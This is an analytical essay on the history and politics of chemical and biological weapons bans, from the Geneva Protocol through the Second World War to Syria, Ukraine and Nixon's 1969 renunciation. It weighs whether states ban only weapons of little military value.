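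Palazzo's argument is more convincing, partly because Edmonds's verdict is suspect. It contradicted much of what he had written about gas before the Second World War, and in the same note he remarked that nobody had used gas in 1939–45. If that non-use helped persuade him that gas was worthless, his verdict can't explain it.

Commanders' requests in 1918 are better evidence of gas's military value. In April General Rawlinson wrote to Winston Churchill, then minister of munitions, to ask when he could have mustard gas shells, because his men felt that the enemy had an advantage. All the main armies planned to fire more gas in 1919. A weapon can be worth having without being decisive, so Haber's complaint that gas never changed the face of the war applies too strict a test.

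But Rawlinson wanted mustard gas because the Germans were already using it, and we can't tell from his letter whether either side benefited from both having it. If British and German gunners both have to work in masks, both fire more slowly and neither clearly gains. Gas had real one-sided value, especially when a new agent appeared, but its mutual value between well-equipped armies was probably close to zero or negative. Two rivals in that position have reason to give up a weapon together, as in the repeated-encounter example.

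### The bans of 1922 and 1925

The Versailles Treaty forbade Germany to make or import poison gas. Delegates considered a general ban at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, where a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised against singling out gas for a ban. They thought the only practicable limit was to forbid its use against cities and other large groups of noncombatants, as states might do with high explosives. Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, pushed through an absolute ban on first use instead. Price and Tannenwald write that he would have accepted the experts' position if he had met stiff opposition.

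He met little opposition; the other delegates thought the ban repeated older rules and would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The ban never came into force because France objected to the treaty's article on submarines. Even so, the experts had wanted to keep gas available for use against armies, and a politician overruled them.

Price and Tannenwald think the ban owed a lot to accident. After the First World War, the chemical industry and the gas warfare lobby in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of gas, hoping to win protective tariffs and save the army's chemical departments. Opponents of gas repeated the same frightening predictions, and the alarmed public demanded a ban. If states give up only weapons they think are weak, advertising the power of gas should have made a ban harder to get. However, people were imagining gas falling on their own cities.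 They feared what gas would do if both sides had it, which is a reason to give it up.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 took over the Washington clause. It banned the use of gas in war but not making or storing it, and provided no inspections or penalties. Weekly counts some 30 states that reserved the right to retaliate. As Price explains, most of the reservations freed a state from its obligations to any power that violated the protocol, which turned the ban into a pledge not to use gas first. By comparison, the unratified 1923 draft rules for bombing would have restricted air forces from the first day of a war.

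The United States, which had proposed the Washington ban, did not ratify the Geneva Protocol until 1975. Senator David Reed objected that the protocol would force Americans to shoot, shell and bayonet the next "savage race" they fought, instead of using gas to blind its soldiers for an hour and disarm them. Germany had made a similar argument for using chlorine.

### Ethiopia and China

Italy broke the protocol about ten years after signing it. It invaded Ethiopia in late 1935 and wanted a quick victory. The Ethiopian soldiers mostly fought barefoot and had no protective clothing. Italian aircraft first dropped mustard gas bombs, then flew in groups of 9 to 15 to spray the liquid over troops, villagers, cattle and rivers. Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, asked what guarantee there was that a country that had used gas in Africa would not use it in Europe.

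Japan, which had not ratified the protocol, used gas extensively in China from 1937. The Chinese claimed 886 instances by 1939, and their protests to the League of Nations brought no help.

In both wars the attacker had no reason to fear gas in return, so the cases support the retaliation theory. They also support the low-value theory, because gas is much more useful against people without masks. Price and Tannenwald offer another explanation. Europeans had long treated the rules of war as rules among "civilised" nations, and Italy argued that Ethiopia did not qualify as one. The Ethiopians were unprotected, unable to retaliate and in Italian eyes uncivilised, so we can't tell from their case which of these mattered most.

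### Decisions not to use gas, 1939–1945

Most governments expected gas in the next European war. Britain had issued more than 38 million masks to civilians by 1939, and Germany eventually issued over 28 million. By 1945 the belligerents had prepared more than half a million tons of chemical weapons, according to Weekly, and had secretly moved some of them close to the fighting. The main European belligerents did not use them against one another on the battlefield.

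In the summer of 1940, when a German invasion seemed imminent, the British seriously debated using gas. Britain had promised not to use it first and had started the war with only a small stock of mustard gas. At least some people in authority therefore thought gas would help, and the pledge did not stop them from discussing it. The Germans never landed, so nobody knows whether Britain would have kept its pledge. Price admits that the taboo owes a good deal to luck of this kind, because the circumstances that would have tested it never arose.

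Four years later the pressure to use gas came from Churchill, now prime minister. German V-1 flying bombs were hitting London, and the British Joint Planning Staff considered responding with gas but advised against it, mainly because it would probably start chemical warfare across Europe. On 6 July 1944 Churchill told them to think again and asked for a "cold-blooded calculation" of how Britain would benefit from using gas. He wanted it done by sensible people, not "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists". He imagined drenching the cities of the Ruhr, but said he would use gas only if it was "life or death for us" or would shorten the war by a year.

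Britain did not use gas. Its planners objected because of the risk of retaliation in kind, and they did not claim that gas was useless. Churchill's test did not treat gas as forbidden, but it set a strict condition for breaking the rule, since commanders do not normally have to show that a weapon will shorten a war by a year before using it.

The planners did not know how bad retaliation could have been. In December 1936 a German chemist, Gerhard Schrader, had discovered tabun while working on insecticides. Tabun is a nerve agent, which stops the body from controlling its muscles. In animal tests it killed within 10 to 15 minutes. It is almost odourless and can enter through the skin. The German military quickly saw its value. Germany discovered the more toxic sarin in 1938 and had a nerve agent factory working in Silesia by 1942. The Allies learned of these weapons only in April 1945, when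 they captured some.

Germany was losing the war and had nerve agents far better than any gas its enemies possessed, but it did not use them on the battlefield. Moral revulsion can't have held its leaders back, because they were killing people with gas by the million in their camps. Low military value doesn't convincingly explain their restraint either. Fear of retaliation is a better explanation, since the Allies could have replied with mustard gas, and German leaders presumably could not be sure that nobody else had discovered nerve agents. That fear explains the last weeks of the war less well, because the regime had little left to protect, but by then Germany may not have been able to deliver much gas.

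Two accidents show how carefully commanders handled the risk. At Bari in Italy, German bombers hit an Allied ship carrying 100 tons of mustard gas bombs, and the gas killed 83 people and injured 617. On the Anzio bridgehead, a German shell struck an American gas dump, and the gas drifted towards the German lines. The American commander quickly sent word to his German counterpart that it was not an attack, and the Germans did not respond with gas. Both men evidently understood the rule against using gas and wanted it to last.

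The war against Japan is the hardest case for the retaliation theory. Japanese soldiers fought from caves and tunnels that bombs and shells could not easily reach, but a gas that sinks into low places might have reached them. Planners discussed using gas in the invasions of Iwo Jima and of Japan itself, and rejected it both times. Price and Tannenwald write that gas would have been enormously effective and that there was no threat of retaliation. The United States was also not a party to the Geneva Protocol. Price adds that other restraints were weakening by 1945, because President Roosevelt, a firm opponent of gas, had died and racist propaganda had made gassing the Japanese more acceptable to many Americans.

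"No threat" is a slight overstatement. Japan had gas and had used it in China, though it could not have attacked American cities with it on any scale. Until Germany surrendered in May 1945, after the battle for Iwo Jima had ended, American use of gas in the Pacific might also have led Germany to use it in France or Italy. For about three months after the surrender, the United States could have used gas with very little to fear. It burned Japanese cities and dropped two atomic bombs during those months, so its restraint with gas did not come from a general reluctance to kill horribly.

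### Five explanations

Weekly ranks fear of retaliation as the strongest restraint on gas and law as the weakest. He believed in 1988 that nobody since the First World War had used gas against a country with a credible ability to retaliate with gas. This is strong evidence that the threat of retaliation works, but the war in the Pacific suggests that countries do not always use gas when that threat is absent.

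The idea that states ban only weapons of little military value best fits the early part of the Second World War. Gas offered little against troops with good masks, and before nerve agents it hindered any army that wanted to advance quickly over the ground it had gassed. The idea fits the later part of the war badly, because gas had more military value once Germany had the nerve agent tabun and the Americans were fighting Japanese troops in caves.

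Armies were also unprepared for gas warfare in 1939. Germany had limited stocks, and Britain and the United States had little gas. But Britain could have fought effectively with gas by December 1941, and both sides kept producing it for years afterwards, so a lack of supplies can't explain a decision not to use it in 1944. The shortage may have mattered at the beginning, when using gas would have set the pattern for the rest of the war.

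According to Price, Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995) uses organisational culture, meaning an army's settled beliefs about how it should fight, to explain both the lack of preparation and the non-use of gas. Legro does not dismiss the legal prohibition altogether. Weekly similarly mentions professional soldiers who considered gas an affront to the art and honour of their profession. The argument between Churchill and his planners fits this account quite well, since a civilian demanded gas and officers resisted, although the officers gave a strategic reason. Palazzo's history makes the theory harder to accept as a complete explanation. The British army had made gas routine by 1918, so some further cause must have changed its culture between the wars.

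Price and Tannenwald attribute much of the non-use of gas in the Second World War to the taboo against it. They report that historians nearly agree on three causes: warnings of retaliation, abhorrence reinforced by public opinion and the Geneva Protocol, and armies' lack of preparation. None of the major studies they reviewed treats the prohibition as irrelevant. They argue that the first and third causes depend partly on the second, because the stigma shaped what armies prepared for and feared.

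### The "realist dictum"

Realism predicts no such influence. Price and Tannenwald write that the taboo "defies the realist dictum that only useless weapons are banned". Their first objection is that armies often rated gas highly. The dispute over its usefulness, which included arguments about wind and supply, never ended in agreement that gas was worthless.

A realist can answer that a favourable assessment of gas is not enough, because gas had to achieve more than the same effort spent on high explosive, after allowing for the enemy's response. Some of its strongest supporters also had an interest in protecting their own departments. This answer is fair for Europe, where both sides had masks and gas of their own. It works poorly for the Pacific, where high explosive was a bad substitute for gas and Japan's response would have been weak.

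Price and Tannenwald also object that the stigma itself kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. Without it, they think, armies would probably have added gas to their arsenals and used it without much controversy. Officers who found gas awkward to use in 1939 were judging a weapon their armies had neglected for twenty years, partly because of the ban. Price cites Germany as evidence, where chemical weapons had low priority partly because of the legal restraints.

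Realists reply that the 1899 declaration and the old disgust at poison did not prevent armies from filling up to half their shells with gas by 1918. When governments thought they needed gas, they developed it within months. Twenty years later they again built up huge stocks, regardless of public feeling. If governments disregard the stigma whenever they urgently need gas, the stigma explains little. This argument accounts for the production of gas better than its use, because armies used their stocks in the First World War but left them in depots in the Second.

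Price and Tannenwald also ask why armies should have dreaded retaliation with gas more than retaliation with incendiary bombs or submarines, which did not deter anyone for long. A realist can answer without appealing to morality. "No gas" is a clear rule that a single shell unmistakably breaks, whereas bombing can spread gradually from military targets to cities. But the nature of gas was not enough to establish that rule. In 1922 the experts wanted to ban gas only against noncombatants, and Hughes could present an absolute ban as nothing new because the seemingly insignificant declaration of 1899 already existed. So the treaties probably mattered even to governments with no moral objection to gas, because each side could learn from them where the other expected it to stop.

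### How far the claim survives

The great-power version of the argument fits this case poorly. The leading powers were still interested in gas when they banned its first use, and they kept preparing to fight with it. They also did not press the ban on weaker states. Italy and Japan used gas on weaker enemies, and the other powers did not stop them.

The strong version can fit the war in Europe if "real military value" means value after the enemy has retaliated. But it then no longer means that states ban only weak weapons, because they could also give up a powerful one when both sides have it, as Germany's unused nerve agents suggest. The tendency version fits more easily, because gas was useful but seldom indispensable, and states accepted a ban that left them their stocks and their right to retaliate.

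Royse's claim that no power had voluntarily curbed an effective weapon to its own disadvantage also fits the war in Europe, where neither side gave up an obvious advantage by not using gas. The Pacific comes closer to a counterexample. The United States had gas, faced little danger of an equal reply and was under no treaty obligation, but it sent soldiers against the caves without using it. If gas would have worked as well there as Price and Tannenwald believe, American troops suffered because of the restraint.

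## Chemical weapons since 1945

The leading military powers kept large stocks of gas for more than forty years after the Second World War, then agreed in 1993 to destroy them. The armies that used lethal gas on the battlefield in that period were mostly weak. In 2020 the historian Bret Devereaux tried to explain both facts in *Collections*, an essay series on his blog ACOUP. He thinks that a modern army gains almost nothing from gas, and that giving it up therefore took no moral courage. His general conclusion combines the strong version of the claim with the great-power version.

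### Why a modern army might not want gas

Devereaux starts from the low cost of protection against gas, a point he takes from Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who helped persuade the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons in 1969. A mask with filters and a protective suit cost roughly $500 per soldier, less than his rifle, and make thousands of tons of gas almost useless, whereas nothing a soldier can wear will stop a one-ton bomb.

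*Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection* (Meselson 1990) compares gas with high explosive in more detail. On a typical calm night, about a ton of the nerve agent sarin, or five tons of mustard gas, would cause heavy casualties among unprotected people across an open square kilometre. Delivering the sarin would take about 300 heavy artillery shells. Against soldiers without masks, gas can match or beat the same weight of high explosive, and it can do much better against men in foxholes, which protect them from shell fragments. Against soldiers with masks and suits, high explosive does better. Influential studies for the US Army reached this conclusion in the 1960s. Because no treaty on gas yet bound the United States, these studies are better evidence of low military value than anything armies did after the ban.

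Meselson also found that the planners who warned Churchill about retaliation in 1944 had told him that gas was unlikely to do more than high explosive. Doubts about its usefulness, as well as fear of retaliation, probably helped keep gas out of the war in Europe.

Devereaux argues that since the First World War the best armies have learned to hide and disperse under fire, and to attack by moving quickly around the enemy instead of straight at him. He calls this the modern system, a term from Stephen Biddle's book *Military Power* (2004). Mustard gas can stay on the ground for days, so an attacker who uses it must cross or avoid the ground he has poisoned. Sarin evaporates quickly, but it is expensive, hard to store and less effective than high explosive against a well-equipped enemy.

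Some armies cannot fight this way. They may lack the vehicles, radios or training, or serve a dictator who fears a coup and won't let junior officers make decisions. Such armies tend to dig in, and many can't afford masks, so gas can work against them. A modern army could gas them too but does not need to. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition lost 292 soldiers killed in action, while Iraq lost more than 25,000. The main users of gas are therefore weak armies fighting each other and governments terrorising civilians.

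As further evidence, Devereaux compares gas with landmines and cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The United States, Russia, China and India have refused to join the treaties against either weapon, but all four joined the treaty against gas. He infers that they expect to need mines and cluster munitions but not gas. The comparison shows that revulsion alone won't make a great power give up a weapon it wants, but not that revulsion made no difference to gas, which had a much older stigma than landmines as well as a lower military value. Devereaux also cites the destruction of gas stocks as a sign that armies see no future use for them, but the treaty requires members to destroy their stocks whether or not their armies see a use for them.

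Gas may still have military value against a protected army because it forces soldiers into masks and suits, but according to Meselson, how much this hampers them depends on the weather. The full American suit has the effect of adding 10 degrees Fahrenheit to the temperature, and in hot weather soldiers doing heavy work must rest often, open the suit or risk collapse. In cool or temperate weather, exercises with trained troops showed little effect on whether they completed their missions. Gas must also achieve more than the same guns and aircraft could with other weapons. Meselson's example is the Bigeye, an American bomb meant to spray nerve agent on enemy runways so that repair crews would have to work in suits. The attacker would have risked expensive aircraft and crews to deliver it, while the defender could have made up the lost time by sending more labourers.

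Devereaux predicts that chemical warfare would return if someone found an agent that defeated masks and suits. Nobody has been able to test this. According to Meselson, chemists had screened hundreds of thousands of substances since 1915 without finding anything better than the nerve and blister agents that armies already had. Devereaux's other prediction, about which armies use gas and against whom, can be tested against the wars since 1980.

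### Iraq's war with Iran

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980. When its attempt at mobile warfare failed, its army turned to gas, first to break up massed infantry assaults and later to clear ground for its own attacks. Some Iranian units did not have enough rifles, and many of their soldiers were children. Devereaux regards the use of gas as a sign of Iraqi weakness. Iraq had bought modern weapons, but its officers could not use them in the modern way.

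Analysts disagreed about the effect of gas on the Iran-Iraq war, which ended in stalemate in 1988. Some thought the effect was major, especially in that year's offensives, when Iraq fired nerve agents and recaptured the Faw peninsula. Meselson thought gas had only a minor effect on the outcome. He accepted that it could have worked locally against Iran's poorly trained militias, mainly by frightening them, but Iran attributed only a very small fraction of its battle casualties to gas. He gave more weight to the revolutionary government's purge of professional officers and to Iran's shortage of tanks, guns and aircraft. Iranian defence spending fell by more than half between 1984 and 1987, while Iraq's held steady.

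The low casualty figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Meselson himself wrote, about the First World War, that casualties are never an adequate measure of a weapon's military effect. If gas drove militiamen from their trenches, it could help an attack succeed while killing few of them. He quotes a study for the Assembly of the Western European Union, which found that gas had only slight tactical effects but further demoralised the Iranians. Gas was probably useful to Iraq but not decisive.

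This is roughly what Devereaux would expect, though the retaliation theory fits as well. Iran had few masks at first and little ability to retaliate with gas. Meselson believed that every force attacked with gas since 1918 had lacked masks at the beginning, and most of those forces had no gas of their own either, so it is hard to tell which theory better explains the record.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

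Governments began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. The Geneva Protocol had left them free to make gas and, in practice, to retaliate with it. The new treaty forbids members to develop, produce, store, transfer or use chemical weapons at all. It allows police to use tear gas, but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. It came into force on 29 April 1997, four days after the United States ratified it, according to the U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2022).

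Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague watch. The inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants, because many of the weapons' ingredients have ordinary industrial uses. The OPCW's 2027 budget pays for 241 of these industrial inspections, according to the British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another member's territory, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

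Six states declared stocks when they joined the Chemical Weapons Convention: India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Albania declared some later. By 2021, members had destroyed under inspection more than 98% of the world's stocks, and only the United States, of these seven, had not finished, the Arms Control Association (2021) reported. The United States destroyed its last munitions in July 2023. Later that year Roper, in *Statement to the 104th Session of the Executive Council*, welcomed on Britain's behalf the destruction of all declared stockpiles.

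This is a much larger sacrifice than the promises of 1899 or 1925, since the United States and the Soviet Union had each held tens of thousands of tons of chemical agents. It is less clear whether they had stopped wanting them. Devereaux argues that both superpowers spent the Cold War looking for a good way to use gas against each other and never found one. But in 1990, when negotiations were well advanced, American factories were still making a new artillery shell that released nerve agent. Meselson suggests that institutional pressures help explain such purchases, and Devereaux thinks that armies often look for uses for weapons they already own. Both are plausible, but the United States had not wholly lost interest in chemical weapons if it was still buying them.

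The United States could have scrapped its own gas without a treaty if gas was nearly worthless to it, but it wanted a treaty because other states had gas too. Richard Price, in his history of the chemical weapons taboo, describes a long tradition of despising poison as a weapon that lets the weak kill opponents they could not beat in an open fight. By the 1980s people were calling gas the poor man's atomic bomb. Arab governments argued that they should not have to renounce it while Israel kept nuclear weapons, and Egypt has still not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

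Gas adds almost nothing to what a state with precision bombs and nuclear weapons can already do. A poorer state has worse alternatives, and even a modest stock of gas may force a stronger invader to fight in masks and protective suits. The stronger state therefore gives up little by accepting a ban, which also removes a threat to its troops. The claim that states ban weapons of little value to great powers explains the Chemical Weapons Convention better than it explains the earlier bans on expanding bullets and gas.

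But weaker states had their own reasons to join, since armies had mostly used gas against people who could not protect themselves. Iran, which had recently suffered gas attacks, joined in 1997. South Korea gave up its stock although North Korea, which stayed outside the treaty, probably kept a large one. This is a possible exception to Royse's sentence, but South Korea probably lost little, because it had stronger conventional forces and an alliance with the United States.

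### Syria

Syria had not joined the Convention when reports of chemical attacks in its civil war began in early 2013. That August, sarin killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. Under the threat of American air strikes, the government of Bashar al-Assad joined the treaty within weeks and handed over the stocks it declared. This is close to what the great-power version predicts. But Assad's forces went on using chemical weapons after Syria joined.

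Devereaux argues that chemical weapons were useful to Assad because his alternatives were poor. His army was short of men and fought badly, so the war became a series of long sieges. His air force had few modern bombs and dropped barrel bombs filled with explosives, nails and scrap. The people under attack, most of them civilians, had no protection against gas, so it was more effective than it would have been against a modern army. It only had to work better than barrel bombs to be worth using.

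Devereaux adds that Assad was already isolated, and presumably gambled that using gas would not isolate him much further. A ruler who depended more on foreign support might have decided differently. This concession means that a stigma can restrain even a government with no scruples, because using the weapon could lose it foreign support. Price and Tannenwald could accept most of this account of Syria without giving up their view of the taboo.

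Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government has cooperated with the inspectors. In October 2025 the OPCW's executive council approved faster destruction of whatever remained of his programme (OPCW, 2026). The inspectors verified the destruction of 42 chemical munitions in August 2026, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero. So some of the weapons had survived for more than a decade after Syria joined the treaty.

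### Russia's war in Ukraine

Ukraine is a harder test of Devereaux's argument because two large industrial armies have fought there for years along a slow-moving front, often from trenches and dugouts. The use of tear gas there can't directly refute him, since he wrote before the full-scale invasion of 2022 and excluded non-lethal chemicals from his argument. But it can show whether a well-armed state finds gas worth using alongside its other weapons.

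In May 2023 a Russian soldier described on state television how the army used tear gas to "smoke out" Ukrainian troops, according to Overt Defense's *United States* (2024). A year later the US State Department accused Russia of also using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. The department thought the likely motive was to dislodge soldiers from fortified positions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses Russia of Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*. That month the OPCW considered Russia's and Ukraine's accusations against each other insufficiently substantiated.

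Two laboratories working separately found CS, a common police tear gas, in a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian front-line trench (OPCW, 2024). The next year they found it again in grenades from dugouts (OPCW, 2025), and a third visit also confirmed CS. The inspectors did not identify the user. According to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, their mandate was to check whether the grenades were on the front line and did not cover where the grenades had come from.

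The evidence for chloropicrin comes from governments. Dutch and German intelligence services concluded that Russian troops were using both chemicals as standard practice, with the support of their military leadership, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2025). The United States (2025) told the OPCW that an American laboratory had found chloropicrin and CS in a mask filter from an attack in November 2024.

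With OPCW assistance, Ukraine investigated one attack and in November 2026 published findings that for the first time connected the tear gas to the Russian military. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) describes a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that investigators say shows a drone dropping the grenade in September 2024. The investigators also found that a Russian state defence company mass-produces such grenades and that a military arsenal supplies them to the front, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*.

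Russia denies using chemical weapons. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy called the Telegram post a fabrication. He also accused Ukraine of using chloropicrin and riot-control agents, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. The case against Russia over CS is now strong. The case over chloropicrin rests on the findings of several allied governments, and the OPCW has published no confirmation.

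The Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield* explains that Russian drones drop gas grenades into trenches and dugouts to force soldiers into the open, where artillery or other drones can kill them. The gas itself kills very few people. By July 2025 Ukraine had counted more than 9,000 attacks and attributed at least three deaths directly to chemical exposure, though the Dutch ministry believes that conventional weapons killed far more men after they left cover. American troops used CS tear gas with conventional weapons in Vietnam, and Meselson observed that armies have nearly always used non-lethal gases this way, to make lethal weapons more effective against soldiers without masks.

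Ukraine's count of chemical attacks had passed 12,500 by March 2026, according to Ukraine (2026), and 14,000 by November. These rounded figures imply roughly 430 attacks a month between July 2025 and March 2026, and perhaps 180 a month afterwards. *Ukraine provides The Hague with proof of Russian chemical weapons violations* (2025), published in Ukrainska Pravda, reports 844 attacks in the busiest month for which Ukraine gave a figure, around the end of 2024. The totals don't show whether Russian units found gas less useful or recorded attacks fell for some other reason.

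A supporter of Devereaux could answer that Russia's army has reverted to static warfare, in which he always expected gas to be useful. The slow front is independent evidence of this, so the answer isn't circular. But it limits his claim, because he described gas as the resort of states without first-rate armies, and a slow front between two heavily armed states can evidently make it useful too. A dugout protects men from explosions and fragments but not from gas, so a cheap tear-gas grenade may achieve what an explosive grenade of the same weight cannot.

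None of the findings from Ukraine involves mustard gas or a nerve agent on the battlefield. Russia evidently had access to nerve agents, since several Western governments blame it for poisoning Sergei Skripal and Alexei Navalny with one. The deadlier gases may be less attractive to Russia because Ukrainian troops have masks. Devereaux also pointed out that a state that has destroyed its stocks would have to restart production during a war. If that deterred Russia, the treaty is part of the reason for its restraint. Russian leaders may also fear how Ukraine's allies would respond. The public evidence isn't enough to choose between these explanations.

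The violations have had diplomatic consequences. The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot* reports that 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop in November 2026. The same week, Russia failed for the fourth time to win a seat on the OPCW's executive council, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*. But no one has forced Russia to stop, whereas the United States forced Syria to join the treaty. The claim that states tend to ban weapons of little military value explains this pattern best. The ban appears to have held for gases that require large stocks and do little against troops wearing masks, but to have failed for a cheap irritant that helps an army clear trenches.

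### How sincere is the opposition to gas?

Russia's government denies using gas and does not try to justify it, so it still seems to think an open admission would be damaging. Ordinary people may also condemn gas because they think others expect it. Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2022), in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, tested this on the American public with three list experiments, a method that lets people report an embarrassing opinion without revealing that they personally hold it.

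A list experiment randomly divides respondents into two groups. One group sees a list of harmless statements, and the other sees the same list plus a sensitive one, here a statement supporting the use of chemical weapons. Respondents report how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. Because the groups are random, the difference between their average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement. If the averages were 2.0 and 2.3, for example, about 30% of people would support using chemical weapons. If only 18% said so when asked directly, about 12% would be hiding their view.

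From the three experiments, the researchers estimate that between 10% and 17% of Americans misreport their preferences, and they call these people insincere norm-holders. In a 2022 article for the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, they warn that hidden supporters could back a future president who wanted to use chemical weapons, since voters don't have to explain their choice in a secret ballot. They also think a severe shock could weaken the norm against chemical weapons, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 weakened the American norm against torture.

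The result means that polls overstate private opposition to gas, but it does not show that the taboo is imaginary. People hide a view only if they expect others to disapprove of it, and that expectation can restrain a politician who has no objection to gas himself. The experiments also measured what the public would support, which may differ from what officers would recommend. An officer deciding whether to ask for gas would have to consider the enemy's masks and the other weapons available to his own side.

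## Biological weapons

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, more than twenty years before it agreed to give up gas. Biological weapons use living organisms, or poisons that organisms make, to cause disease in people, animals or crops. No treaty obliged the United States to give them up, and it asked for nothing in return. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of both biological weapons and gas in war, but the United States had not ratified it.

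Wilson (2026), in *Why you should think of a shovel*, explains decisions like this one by arguing that biological weapons are almost useless in war and dangerous to their owner, so people dropped them as they would any other bad tool. Even a tyrant, he says, has no reason to break a treaty for a "lousy" weapon. American officials in 1969 did doubt that biological weapons were useful, but they did not think them weak.

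### Why their value was disputed

In October 1969, the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the US president on foreign and military policy, described biological agents as highly toxic and relatively cheap, and wrote that a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles. No conventional weapon could affect so many unprotected people at that price.

The same officials considered the effects hard to predict and confine, even inside a large target area. An attacker depends on the weather and may expose his own troops or an ally's towns. Victims take days to fall ill, so disease can't stop an assault already under way. Wilson adds the example of covid-19, which by his estimate killed about 18 million people in three years after a single virus infected one person. This example exaggerates the danger to an attacker, because not every disease that armies have studied spreads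 easily between people.

Officials also disagreed about how controllable the weapons were. According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, large secret field trials run by the American armed forces in the 1960s demonstrated the weapons' "mass killing power". Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, reprints an interagency paper of November 1969 that calls control of the affected area uncertain. But a footnote in the paper says that although the weapons needed large safety zones, testing so far suggested they could be controlled except in a strategic attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland.

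A retired general who once led the American programme had gone much further in 1964, claiming that spreading disease over the Soviet Union could stop a Soviet conventional attack on Western Europe (Wampler 2001, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*).

Field trials can show how many people a weapon might harm, but a government also has to ask whether it could do the same job another way. The United States could already destroy a city immediately with a nuclear weapon. The National Security Council staff thought that lethal biological weapons, even if they worked, would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. Their value over replacement was therefore very low for a state with thousands of nuclear warheads, but could be high for a state with none.

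### The 1969 review

Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked for a review of the chemical and biological programmes in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of them. The American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had already made both programmes unpopular. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, ordered the review in May. That summer a panel of the president's science advisers recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks. In October Lee DuBridge, the chief science adviser, urged Kissinger to finish the review quickly and publicize any renunciation widely.

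The National Security Council staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Retaliation in kind would come too late and would probably achieve no military objective. The staff also saw little use for incapacitating agents, which were meant to make people ill without killing most of them, except in first use against an unprepared and unsophisticated enemy that could not escalate. The staff took this to mean "third world" countries.

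The interagency paper in Mauroni also gives arguments for keeping the weapons. They might deter others from using similar ones, and they were an inexpensive precaution against a technical surprise. Incapacitating agents might help to prepare an amphibious landing or disrupt the enemy's rear. A government that closed its production plant would need two or three years to make militarily useful quantities again. The paper's arguments against keeping the weapons were that control of them was uncertain, that they were not needed as a deterrent, and that they caused difficulties in arms control negotiations.

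By 17 November every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) wanted to keep only defensive research. Kissinger recommended the same to Nixon, plus enough offensive research to guard against surprise. One argument he passed on was that American nuclear weapons already deterred a strategic biological attack.

The National Security Council met the next day. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the programme as a deterrent that cost only $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems. He said it would be a catastrophe if the United States could not respond to an attack. DuBridge answered that the disease might take two weeks to appear, that a reply might take another two weeks, and that nobody was sure how the disease would spread.

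After DuBridge had spoken, Wheeler more or less gave way. He said that the Joint Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and that he would like a minimal defensive research programme. His statement is useful evidence of how the military valued these weapons, because he made it in secret and had every incentive to defend what the services owned. The Joint Chiefs saw some value in biological weapons, but not enough to fight to keep them. Laird said later in the meeting that biological weapons did not deter anyone and that the country should renounce them.

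Nixon also discussed gas at the same meeting, but he kept the lethal chemical stocks for retaliation, with Laird's and DuBridge's support. Gas takes effect quickly, and retaliating with it would force the attacker's soldiers to wear the same masks and suits as their victims. A biological reply would come weeks later, when the fighting might already be over. Both programmes faced the same critics in the same year, so the difference in military value probably explains much of the difference in outcome. It may not explain all of it, because biological weapons also carried more stigma. Laird had told Kissinger the evening before that nobody could support biological warfare, although people could support biological research.

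### Nixon's decision

On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, publicly citing their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Under the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the country renounced both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons, even in retaliation, and ordered plans for disposing of its stocks. It kept research for defence, including any offensive research needed to work out what to defend against. In February 1970, Nixon extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that organisms make.

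In private Nixon gave more attention to politics. He told the November meeting that the government had little real knowledge of the subject and that public relations were very important. According to Wampler, the day after the announcement Nixon had Kissinger tell White House staff that Lyndon Johnson, his predecessor, could not have achieved it. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

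Wheeler had pointed out that without biological weapons, a president could answer a biological attack only with a massive conventional response or a nuclear one, and that a nuclear response might lead to escalation. Nixon accepted that risk, presumably because he thought a biological response would be of little use.

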